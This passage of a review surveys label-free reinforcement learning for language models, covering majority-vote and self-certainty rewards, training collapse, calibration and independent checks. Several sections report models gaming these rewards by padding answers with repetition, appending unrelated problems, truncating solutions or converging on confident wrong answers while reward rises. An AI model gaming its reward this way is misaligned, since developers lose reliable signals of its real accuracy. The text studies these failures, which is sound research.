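The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters. Majority-vote training raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 55.8% to 83.2%, and on AIME 2024 from 7.9% to 24.0%. Intuitor needed new settings for larger models, because with the original ones the 7B model solved a problem and then started an unrelated one. With a simpler prompt, smaller updates and more samples, Intuitor raised Qwen3-14B from 79.4% to 83.4% on MATH500. Its accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 48.0% to 86.4%, but a model that solved four fifths of a set of competition problems before this training could surely solve most of the word problems too. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these and already answer in the expected form, so they may have less to gain.

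Outside mathematics and programming, the gains are mostly small. Zuo and colleagues tested six models on MATH500 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Majority-vote training added an average of 24 points on MATH500 but only about two on GPQA, where one model got worse. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 37.7% to 37.9%, while training on mathematics with the answer key raised it to 40.3%. Instruction following is an exception. When GPT-4.1 judged responses to general requests, Qwen2.5-14B won 8.5% of comparisons before training, 20.6% after Intuitor and 17.5% after training with the answer key. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reports that researchers have also applied majority votes to questions about images, and warns that a vote can amplify noise when no answer has a clear lead.

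One reason for the difference may be that a long calculation gives a model many chances to slip, and consistency removes slips but cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are under-confident when they reason through mathematics, which fits this explanation.

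## Why do the gains turn into losses?

He et al. trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding one for matching the correct answers and the other for matching its own majority vote. They tested both on three competitions. At first the majority-vote version did as well as the other, or better. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

They then looked for settings that would avoid the decline. For five label-free rewards, they varied the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per problem, the size of each update and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nearly every setting still led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices and kept training, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

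Sharpening alone doesn't explain a collapse. A theorem by He and colleagues assumes that the most frequent answer to each problem never changes. If so, accuracy on the training problems should level off at the share of problems on which the first vote was right, which is often higher than the accuracy of a single sample. But in runs with seven different models, the share of correct rewards eventually fell below 1%. The samples almost certainly agreed on wrong answers to nearly every problem, because when samples disagree, most wrong answers correctly receive no reward. Many votes that had been right must therefore have become wrong. For example, a model that answered 7 to every question would receive the full reward while getting nearly every problem wrong.

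### High scores without right answers

The five rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.107, while 50 tokens at 0.95 have only 0.077, so a hasty answer can score higher than a careful one in which the model is more certain of every step.

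Two other rewards average entropy or log-probability over a solution's tokens. Length alone doesn't lower these rewards, and predictable text raises them. Repetition therefore helps, because the model can easily predict a sentence it has just written. If a solution of 200 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5 nats, adding 200 repetitive tokens at 0.02 nats brings the average down to 0.26, which raises the reward. With both rewards, the model padded its answers with repetition.

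Self-certainty is also an average, and Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness when they computed it with a frozen copy of the starting model. Around the hundredth update, the model being trained began adding a second problem and its solution to its answers. Its answers suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. In the same comparison, training remained stable when the model being trained scored its own answers.

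Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this exploitation. It is not obvious why this would work, since a model that often writes such padding would presumably find it even easier to predict. Other runs suggest that updating the scorer is not enough. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, which uses the current model's scores. Between updates 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. A Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero as its self-certainty rose.

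One of their examples shows how a model can become more confident while its answers get worse. The problem requires the proper divisors of 284, which are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. The best checkpoint listed them correctly. The final checkpoint worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list, then confirmed the incomplete list by writing out products that included 2 × 142. The self-certainty of the whole answer rose from 93.74 to 101.60, because the repeated checks made the text more predictable without correcting the mistake.

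A validation score of zero may exaggerate the loss of ability. The training runs limited answers to 3,072 tokens, and the final model's answer to this problem took 3,641, so some of its answers may have been cut off. Lu and colleagues also report that 24.6% of the solutions in a late Intuitor training batch were correct, though this is still far below the 68.6% they found midway through training.

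He and colleagues found that self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly in their comparison, and that neither collapsed during one pass through the data. They suggest that self-certainty is a less aggressive target than probability. A majority vote depends only on final answers, so a model can't raise it directly by adding or removing text. But this also makes its failure harder to notice. A developer can see that answers have become shorter or repetitive without knowing whether they are right, but can't distinguish growing agreement on a wrong answer from growing agreement on a right one without that knowledge.

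### Hiding the wrong pseudo-labels

If wrong votes cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this on three Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using the same collection of 17,000 problems. They trained one version of each model on correct answers, one on majority votes, and one on only the majority votes that matched the answer key, giving zero weight to problems where the vote was wrong.

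Ordinary majority-vote training improved the models and then quickly made them worse. With the wrong votes hidden, performance stayed stable. A model from another family behaved similarly, as did the models trained on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles. Pseudo-label accuracy also fell before performance dropped sharply, as one would expect if wrong votes caused the drop.

The stable version needs an answer key to find the errors, so it is not label-free. Where the vote is right, it gives every solution the same reward as the key would. The experiment therefore shows that a model can safely become more confident in right answers, and that the harm comes from the problems where the vote is wrong. Lu and colleagues' results make it less likely that hiding problems helps merely by reducing the amount of training, at least for self-certainty. When they randomly discarded 10%, 20% or 40% of the solutions,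 accuracy still peaked at about 73% and then fell to 0%, 3% and 15% respectively.

Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which wrong votes strengthen wrong beliefs, which then produce more wrong votes. The loop can spread only if training on one problem damages answers to others. This may be why 32 problems with wrong votes did no harm in He and colleagues' earlier experiment, since such a small set changed the model only slightly.

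Choosing harder problems as training proceeds could strengthen the loop. In R-Zero, a system described by He and colleagues, one model writes problems and another learns to solve them, using its own majority answers as pseudo-labels. The writer gets the most reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%. This keeps the problems challenging, but even a perfectly calibrated solver would give the wrong pseudo-label to about half of them. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels should therefore fall as the writer gets better at finding such problems.

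### How right answers disappear

A wrong majority vote does the most damage when the correct answer has nearly as many votes. Suppose five of eight solutions give 40 and three give 36, which is correct. The majority-vote reward gives each solution ending in 40 an advantage of +0.77 and each ending in 36 an advantage of −1.29. With an answer key, each solution ending in 36 would get +1.29 and each ending in 40 would get −0.77. If no solution had been correct, the key would have given them all zero, so the vote would not have replaced any useful training signal.

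In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models and two tests, they classed 21.6% of problems as degraded, meaning the model could solve them at first but became less accurate, and only 0.7% as learned, meaning the model went from failing to succeeding. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it leaves out improvements on problems the model could already solve some of the time.

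The losses were concentrated in the weakest model. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct degraded on 53.8% of the problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them. Yet the Llama model's average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it had failed every degraded problem by the end, its accuracy couldn't have exceeded 46.2%. So either it still solved some of these problems part of the time, or the two figures come from different points in training. Either way, a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the losses.

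Early in the Llama model's training on MATH500, while the winning answers were still changing often, 41.1% of the samples were correct. After the votes settled, this fell to 3.3%. If those rates applied to every problem, the chance that a group of eight solutions contained no right answer would rise from about 1% to 76%. Recovery then becomes difficult even with an answer key, because GRPO provides no training signal from a group whose solutions are all wrong. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when right answers can still compete, the extinction window.

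One proposed warning sign, the flip rate, needs no answer key. It is the share of problems whose winning answer has changed since the previous update. It typically rose early in training and then fell before accuracy visibly dropped. The flip rate gives a developer more information than the reward does, but it also falls when a model settles on right answers, so it can show that the opportunity to change the outcome is closing but not whether the winning answer is right.

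### Why the same reward helps and then harms

Lu and colleagues construct a small example in which this reversal is certain. A model can begin its answer to a single problem in one of three ways. The first is hesitant and wrong, the second is right and more certain, and the third is wrong and the most certain of all. Their starting probabilities are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Training multiplies the second by $e^\theta$ and the third by $e^{2\theta}$, then rescales them all, where $\theta$ grows with the amount of training. The probability of a right answer is

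$$p_\theta(\text{right})=\frac{0.19\,e^{\theta}}{0.80+0.19\,e^{\theta}+0.01\,e^{2\theta}}$$

| $\theta$ | Hesitant and wrong | Right | Certain and wrong | Average self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% | 0.67 |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% | 1.48 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% | 2.67 |

At first the right answer mainly replaces the hesitant wrong one, so accuracy rises. Once the hesitant answer is rare, the more certain wrong answer mostly replaces the right one, so accuracy falls. Self-certainty ranks the three answers in the same order throughout, but its covariance with correctness becomes negative because the model now produces them in different proportions. Tomihari and Sato's condition requires that covariance to be positive. A developer could correctly confirm at the start that confident answers were right more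 often, but this would stop being true later in the run.

The example proves only that such a reversal is possible. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues argue that real models go through a similar sequence, in which they begin under-confident, benefit from becoming more decisive, and then become over-confident. On one polynomial division problem, Qwen3-1.7B found the right remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens. After 40 updates with an entropy reward, it gave the same answer in a short solution. After 80 updates, it added five terms incorrectly, answered −5x + 3 and stopped.

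They also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a second thought. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on self-certainty, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third in 80 updates. That drop can't explain every decline in accuracy, though. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency of these words barely changed after the first 20 updates, while accuracy on MATH500 continued to fall.

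The starting model matters as much as the reward. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved after different numbers of updates:

| Model | Reward | Before | 20 updates | 40 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
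| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B got worse from the start. It could already present answers properly, so it could not make the easy gains in presentation that the base model made. The base model's reasoning didn't improve early on either. Its number of right answers, however they were presented, barely changed in the first 20 updates, then fell from 289 to 261 by update 40. (Zhang and colleagues give the last figure as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers. Their own breakdown adds up to 261 right ones.) The rise and the fall may therefore have partly separate causes, and better presentation may have hidden a decline in reasoning that had already begun.

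The table also shows that He and colleagues' ranking of the rewards does not hold for every model. Entropy failed sooner than self-certainty on Qwen2.5-3B but did much better on Qwen3-1.7B.

### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable and that engineering can only change when it happens. Their theorem doesn't establish this, since it predicts a plateau. Their case rests on experiments, which include exceptions. Training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 updates. On the full set of problems, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout the run for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that had already learned to write long solutions. For a base model from the same family, almost none were correct by update 200. A longer run might have ended differently, but collapse clearly doesn't come equally soon for every model.

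Lu and colleagues' selective feedback is a serious attempt to prevent gains from turning into losses. Their method rewards a solution only if it is more certain than most competing solutions at most levels of certainty, so a few extremely confident passages can't decide the result. It also ignores solutions shorter than 550 tokens and skips a problem when all remaining solutions earn the same reward. In a comparison of training batches, the method's accuracy fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, whereas Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%.

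One control tested whether replacing continuous scores with binary rewards could explain the improvement. It gave a reward of 1 to the two solutions with the highest average self-certainty and 0 to the other six. Validation accuracy reached 75.9%, higher than Intuitor's peak, but ended at 6.1%, so binary rewards alone are not enough. This control always rewards two solutions, even if the differences between solutions are tiny. The selective method's ability to skip a problem may be an important part of why its gains last longer.

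In another comparison, excluding short solutions without changing the reward reduced the decline from 7.0 points to 4.0, and the full method reduced it to 0.7. But the longest of these runs had only 115 updates, about one pass through 7,500 problems. The most stable settings tested by He and colleagues lasted almost nine times as many updates before they failed. The selective method delayed the decline in these models, but its runs are too short to show that it prevents collapse.

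Lin and colleagues use the flip rate to intervene earlier. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while a problem's winning answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to other answers that have at least a quarter of the votes. If a problem was once contested but its votes have since settled, the program skips some updates on that problem. For all three models, average accuracy over four tests was 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than with ordinary majority voting. The share of problems that got worse for the Llama model fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

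None of these methods gives the program a way to recognise a stable wrong answer. They slow the process, keep alternatives available for longer, or skip some problems. This can be enough for a short run on a suitable model. For longer runs, there is no good evidence yet that a reward based only on confidence can keep improving a model, though no one has proved that it can't.

### What the time to collapse reveals

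A failed run can still indicate how much a model would gain from training with correct answers. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the update at which fewer than 1% of the rewards in majority-vote training are correct. They measured it for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, then compared it with how much each model improved on AIME 2024 after ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Models that took longer to collapse generally improved more.

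This makes sense if both results depend on what the model can already do. If a model often produces right answers and favours them over wrong ones, majority voting is more often correct at the start of training, and ordinary reinforcement learning has more correct solutions to reward. The collapse step therefore measures something about the starting model that a single accuracy score may not show.

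The usual alternative is to sample many solutions and check whether any is right. He et al. measured how much a model's success rate rose between one attempt and 256, and found that this difference predicted the gains less well. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because 256 random guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one.

With settings chosen to make models fail quickly, the seven models collapsed after a total of 662 updates. He and colleagues estimate that this required 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on the correct answers. Changing the size of the updates or the number of samples affected when the models collapsed but left their ranking fairly stable. Models collapsed sooner with 32 samples per problem, so a larger vote does not protect against collapse.

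The evidence is still limited. Three of the models collapsed between updates 14 and 22 and the other four between updates 112 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. The result also conflicts with the idea that high initial entropy makes a model suitable for this training. In the two families that He and colleagues examined closely, the base models had higher entropy than the versions trained further on examples but collapsed sooner.

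The measure depends on correct answers, although He and colleagues describe it as requiring none. The training doesn't use them, but someone has to compare the rewards with an answer key to know when fewer than 1% are correct. Confidence can therefore help a developer choose a model for further training if the developer has labelled problems for detecting when the model fails.

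## What does the training do to calibration?

Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two options each. On every question it gives its favourite option in 80% of its samples, and the favourite is right on 80 of the questions. The model's confidence is then perfectly calibrated, and a single sample is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Training on the model's own votes makes it give its favourites more often without changing what they are:

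| Favourite's share of samples | Accuracy of a single sample | Favourites that are right | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 0 points | 0.16 |
| 90% | 74% | 80% | 10 points | 0.17 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 20 points | 0.20 |

Accuracy rises by 12 points while calibration gets steadily worse. At the end, the model's confidence is 100% on every question, including the 20 it gets wrong.

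Training can improve the calibration of a model that starts out under-confident. Once any model is 100% confident in every answer, its calibration gap and Brier score both equal its share of wrong answers, so complete over-confidence is easy to recognise in published results.

### Few direct measurements

Most research on label-free training reports only accuracy. A brief search found two sets of calibration measurements for models trained on their own confidence. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that some of the same researchers had trained for an earlier paper. The training used about 14,000 mathematics problems, with self-certainty, entropy or majority votes as the reward. *TTCL* measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a solution. The table shows results for two of the three models on an easier and a harder test.

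| Model | Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Confidence | ECE | AIME 2024 accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 60.6% | 91.1% | 0.305 | 13.8% | 91.1% | 0.773 |
| | Self-certainty | 83.2% | 96.4% | 0.132 | 20.0% | 95.0% | 0.750 |
| | Entropy | 79.0% | 96.7% | 0.177 | 14.2% | 96.0% | 0.818 |
| | Majority vote | 78.2% | 96.2% | 0.180 | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0.822 |
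| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 35.2% | 86.6% | 0.514 | 6.7% | 83.2% | 0.766 |
| | Self-certainty | 47.0% | 89.8% | 0.428 | 6.7% | 87.4% | 0.807 |
| | Entropy | 31.0% | 89.9% | 0.589 | 5.0% | 86.5% | 0.815 |
| | Majority vote | 42.0% | 89.0% | 0.470 | 7.5% | 85.6% | 0.781 |

Across all three models and five tests, confidence rose in 44 of 45 comparisons with the untrained model. The effect on calibration depended mainly on how hard the problems were. On MATH500, ECE fell in eight of nine comparisons because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On the AIME problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose in 24 of 27. A developer who tested only the easier problems would therefore have concluded that the training improved calibration.

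The models were badly calibrated before training too, but this partly reflects the measure, which averages token probabilities. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens. The model writes 95 of them with a probability of 0.97 because they continue familiar phrases, and the other five are real choices with a probability of 0.5. The average is about 0.95, although the model would make the same five choices again only 3% of the time. An average near 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the model would give the same final answer 90% of the time, and the changes during training are more informative than the levels. Vote shares can move much further than these averages, and in the single-problem runs by He and colleagues they rose almost to 100%.

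Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) report the second, more favourable set of measurements in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. They had a frozen model write ten solutions to each problem and ranked the solutions by confidence, measured as the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the final answer. One version of the method trains a separate reward model on these rankings and then applies reinforcement learning. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in four of six combinations of model and test, and raised it by less than half a percentage point in the other two. A simpler version, which trains the model directly on pairs of better- and worse-ranked solutions, raised ECE in five of the six.

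The largest improvement came on easy school science questions, where one model's ECE fell from 16% to 5% while its accuracy stayed at 97%. With only 3% of answers wrong, over-confidence can contribute at most three percentage points to ECE, so at least 13 of the original 16 points came from under-confidence. Raising confidence was therefore the right correction for that model, but van Niekerk and colleagues warn that the method may reinforce errors a model is already confident about.

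Models can also become over-confident by repeatedly revising their answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) prompted two models to criticise and rewrite their own answers over several rounds, and their ECE tended to keep rising.

### Correct answers inflate confidence too

Training with labels can also cause over-confidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with correct answers, its average confidence rose above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence across answers fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods for a smaller Qwen3 model on seven tasks. Training on example answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and preference tuning made the model over-confident.

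Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with correct answers on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Many of the questions were missing some of the necessary paragraphs, which the researchers had removed. After training, they asked the model to write down its confidence in each answer. Its accuracy was 63%, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, which is what a model would get by writing 100% every time. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy was 54% and both measures were 0.46, so it was probably still writing 100%.

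Expected calibration error (ECE) on the training task nevertheless improved from 0.53, because accuracy rose from 40%. On the other questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE worsened from 0.40. Label-free training produced a similar split between easier and harder mathematics.

Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the reward, which is highest when a model puts all its probability on one correct solution. Dividing the probability between several correct solutions earns the same reward, but the model's sampled answers still always agree. When the reward comes from an answer key, this certainty is justified on the training problems but becomes over-confidence when it carries over to new ones. When the reward comes from majority votes, the certainty can be unjustified on the training problems too.

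### Rewarding accurate confidence

The most direct repair is to make the model state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that reward is $p^2$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the model gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

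This second property depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the reward replaced the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer stated at 0% confidence would earn zero, so the model would do better by getting the question wrong on purpose.

On the training task, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62% compared with 63%). The improvement partly carried over to new kinds of question. On the other six question sets, ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with ordinary training.

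*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports less success training Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a similar reward. After 437 updates, the model still stated an average confidence of about 0.92, while its accuracy in different parts of the run ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The runs were only lightly tuned. The training may have failed because GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses, so it can learn little from a model that nearly always states the same confidence.

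Ma and colleagues found that RLCR made Qwen3-8B better calibrated but less accurate than ordinary training did. They argue that the two goals conflict when a model is over-confident. If correct solutions tend to be more confident, making them more likely also raises average confidence, which the calibration reward pushes down. Their calculation treats accuracy, the target that confidence should match, as fixed. In practice accuracy also rises during training, which narrows the gap between the two, so the conflict may be less severe than the calculation suggests.

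Their solution is to separate the two objectives. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reward for correctness changes only how it writes the first part, and the reward for calibration changes only the second. The calibration reward also uses the share of right answers in the whole group of solutions. If five of eight are right, 62.5% is a steadier target than the 100% or 0% from a single solution. Across five mathematics tests, this lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy as high as after ordinary training.

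Even with separate objectives, the model's reasoning can still become concentrated on fewer answers. The model can learn to write "60%" after an answer that it gives in every sample, so a user who measures confidence by token probabilities or agreement between samples may still get an inflated figure.

### Vote shares as targets

RLCR and the method of Ma and colleagues both need correct answers. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced test-time calibration learning (TTCL), which uses the model's own votes instead. Suppose the model answers 36 in 20 of 32 samples and 40 in eight. TTCL rewards 36 as the correct answer, but it rewards the model for stating a confidence close to each answer's share of the votes, which is 62.5% for 36 and 25% for 40.

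They also tried using the pseudo-label for both purposes, so that the target after 36 was 100%. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, this left ECE at 0.595, compared with 0.065 for TTCL. Unlike TTCL, the pseudo-label version rounds partial confidence up to certainty, which was Roxanne's mistake.

But training on votes also makes the model give its most common answer more often, which raises that answer's share of the votes and therefore the confidence target. When Zhang and colleagues took the targets from the model's current samples, on some problems the model settled on a wrong answer and its stated confidence approached 100%.

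TTCL takes its confidence targets from a stored record of the model's votes before training. After each pass through the questions, the record moves only 1% of the way towards the latest votes. Even after 40 passes, the longest training run, about two thirds of the record still comes from the original model. If an answer's share of the votes started at 30% and immediately jumped to 100%, its confidence target would be only about 53% by the last pass. So TTCL mostly teaches the trained model to report how divided the original model was. This seems right, because agreement carries more information before training rewards it.

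Training improved calibration where the model's original answers varied widely. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.753 to 0.120. On MATH500, the model went from overconfident to underconfident, as its average stated confidence fell from 99% to 77% while its accuracy rose from 84% to 89%. Vote shares can understate accuracy in mathematics, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for base models that reason step by step.

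Some of the figures for factual questions are less dependable. For Qwen3-4B on one set, the reported average confidence is 42% and the accuracy is 10.6%. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between those averages, which is 0.31, but the reported ECE is 0.155.

### Can vote shares correct a shared mistake?

If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its samples, TTCL rewards it for stating 90% confidence in that answer. The method has no information that would lead it to a lower number. Drawing more samples would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

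The mathematical guarantee for TTCL has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that TTCL's calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average difference between an answer's vote share and its true probability of being right. Both objectives are average squared differences between numbers from 0 to 1, so they can't differ by more than 1, and the guarantee is uninformative once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.5. In the example, the difference on that answer is 0.9. A developer can't calculate $\epsilon$ without correct answers, and so can't use the theorem to check whether the vote shares are good enough to use.

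In the experiments, a version of Qwen3-8B that had already received RLCR training on mathematics had an average stated confidence of 86% on trivia, but its accuracy was only 26%. TTCL lowered its confidence to 72%, while accuracy rose to 29%. The remaining gap of 43 points suggests that the model often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, although imperfect training could also explain part of it.

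A few labels can correct some of this. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, measured how much a model's sampled answers differed in meaning. They then used answers of known correctness to fit a two-parameter S-shaped curve that converts this measure into a probability of error, and trained the model to state the resulting probabilities. The model's ECE fell from 42% to 7% on factual questions, and from 32% to 3% on school mathematics problems it hadn't trained on.

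If answers with 90% agreement are right only 60% of the time, such a curve can learn to assign them 60%. It can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because it gives the same probability to any two answers with the same agreement. Labels used this way correct the average effect of a shared bias but not individual confident mistakes.

### When confidence becomes the target

Confidence is useful as evidence because it differs between right and wrong answers. Training that rewards confidence can remove this difference. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, and a program reports the model's most common answer to each question only if it makes up at least 90% of the samples, and otherwise abstains.

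| | Questions | Favourite's share before training | Right favourites | Passed before training | Passed after complete sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 60 | 95% | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| Harder | 40 | 60% | 24 | 0 | 40 |

Before training, the program passes 60 answers, of which three are wrong. After complete sharpening, every favourite has 100% of the samples, so the program passes all 100 answers, of which 19 are wrong. Users receive more than six times as many wrong answers, even though the accuracy of a single sample has risen from 75% to 81%.

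Before training, 70% of the right favourites and 16% of the wrong ones reached the threshold. By Bayes' rule, reaching it multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. After training, all the favourites reach the threshold, so reaching it no longer changes those odds.

Calibration is easier to restore than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer with an answer key could repair the trained model's calibration by telling users to read its 100% as 81%, but every answer would still have the same confidence, so the model would have no basis for abstaining on the harder questions.

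Real training doesn't always destroy that ability. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model trained with ordinary rewards stated confidences that ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. But its answer-token probabilities ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 72% of the time, even though their ECE was 0.36. Neither set of measurements for label-free training includes a comparable result, so it is unknown how much of this information survives training on self-certainty, entropy or majority votes.

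Another problem is that self-certainty has no natural reading as a percentage. A developer must use labelled answers to find out how often solutions with a given score are right, and that relation can change during training. In one run by Lu and colleagues, average self-certainty was higher when validation accuracy was zero than when it was 73%. A developer who measured the relation early in that run and kept using it would have trusted the model most when it was least accurate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends auditing models trained on such rewards for calibration and testing them with an external checker, so that developers don't confuse improvement in the model with reliability of the reward.

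A developer without labels can still preserve some of the evidence by keeping a copy of the original model. In the example above, its vote shares would still separate the 60 easier questions from the 40 harder ones. The program could take answers from the trained model and use the original model's vote shares to decide when to abstain, if training hadn't changed which answers the model favours.

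## Which checks are independent enough?

Critics of Roxanne's reasoning often say she should have made an independent check, such as comparing her gauge with a dipstick. Titelbaum notes that they say very little about what makes a dipstick independent. It doesn't have to be completely separate from the gauge, since she reads both with the same eyes. Complete separation wouldn't be enough either. A coin toss has no connection with the gauge, but she would learn nothing about the fuel from it.

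A better test is to ask how likely the check is to come out differently if the source is wrong. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a check either passes or rejects it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer is right once it has passed:

| Check | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Chance that a passed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the answer with a copy of itself | 0% | 0% | 60% |
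| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| A check that shares half the model's errors | 50% | 5% | 74% |
| A check that shares few of them | 95% | 5% | 97% |

The copy never rejects anything, which is why Titelbaum can treat Roxanne's inquiry as a no-lose investigation. The coin rejects many answers, but right ones as often as wrong ones.

A check's independence is a matter of degree and depends on the kind of error. If Roxanne had marked her dipstick by copying the gauge's readings, she could later use it to detect a stuck needle, but not a gauge that had always read too high.

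Training can also make a check less useful. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are right, and a check passes all of these and rejects 95% of the wrong ones. If training then makes the model write only solutions that pass, in the same proportions as before, the share that are right rises to 69%. But the check can no longer catch any of the model's errors, because the remaining wrong solutions all pass it.

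### Asking the question in other words

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase every training problem. The model in training answers each version eight times. Its most frequent answer to the original becomes the pseudo-label for the rephrased version, and vice versa. The model therefore can't earn the full reward by repeating an answer it gives to only one wording.

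Rephrasing a problem can catch a mistake that depends on the wording, but not a false belief that the model holds under any wording. A model that takes 91 for a prime number, for example, will probably do so however the problem is phrased. Rephrasing can also introduce errors if it accidentally changes the problem.

After training on MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 50.2% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 46.8% after ordinary majority-vote training. Some of the gain came from the additional questions, because ordinary majority-vote training on both versions of each problem reached 48.0%. Training stayed stable on the 7,500 MATH problems but collapsed on another set of about 14,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels still depend partly on the model being trained.

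Their other method takes the votes from a second copy of the model, which moves about 1% of the way towards the current version at each update, and even less later on. This was stable on both sets. An older copy can expose a bad habit the model has just picked up, such as answering 7 to everything, but it shares the model's original mistakes and gradually absorbs new ones. The benefit also varies between studies. *SpeCal* compared this method with ordinary majority voting on two models with eight billion parameters, and the method scored 1.8 points lower on average for both.

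### Asking other models

A model from another developer may make similar mistakes, even though its parameters and perhaps its training data are different. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Each model's repeated estimates varied independently around its own average, but the errors in these averages were similar across models. Their average correlation was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference.

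*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated voters are worth. If $N$ voters have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they count as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

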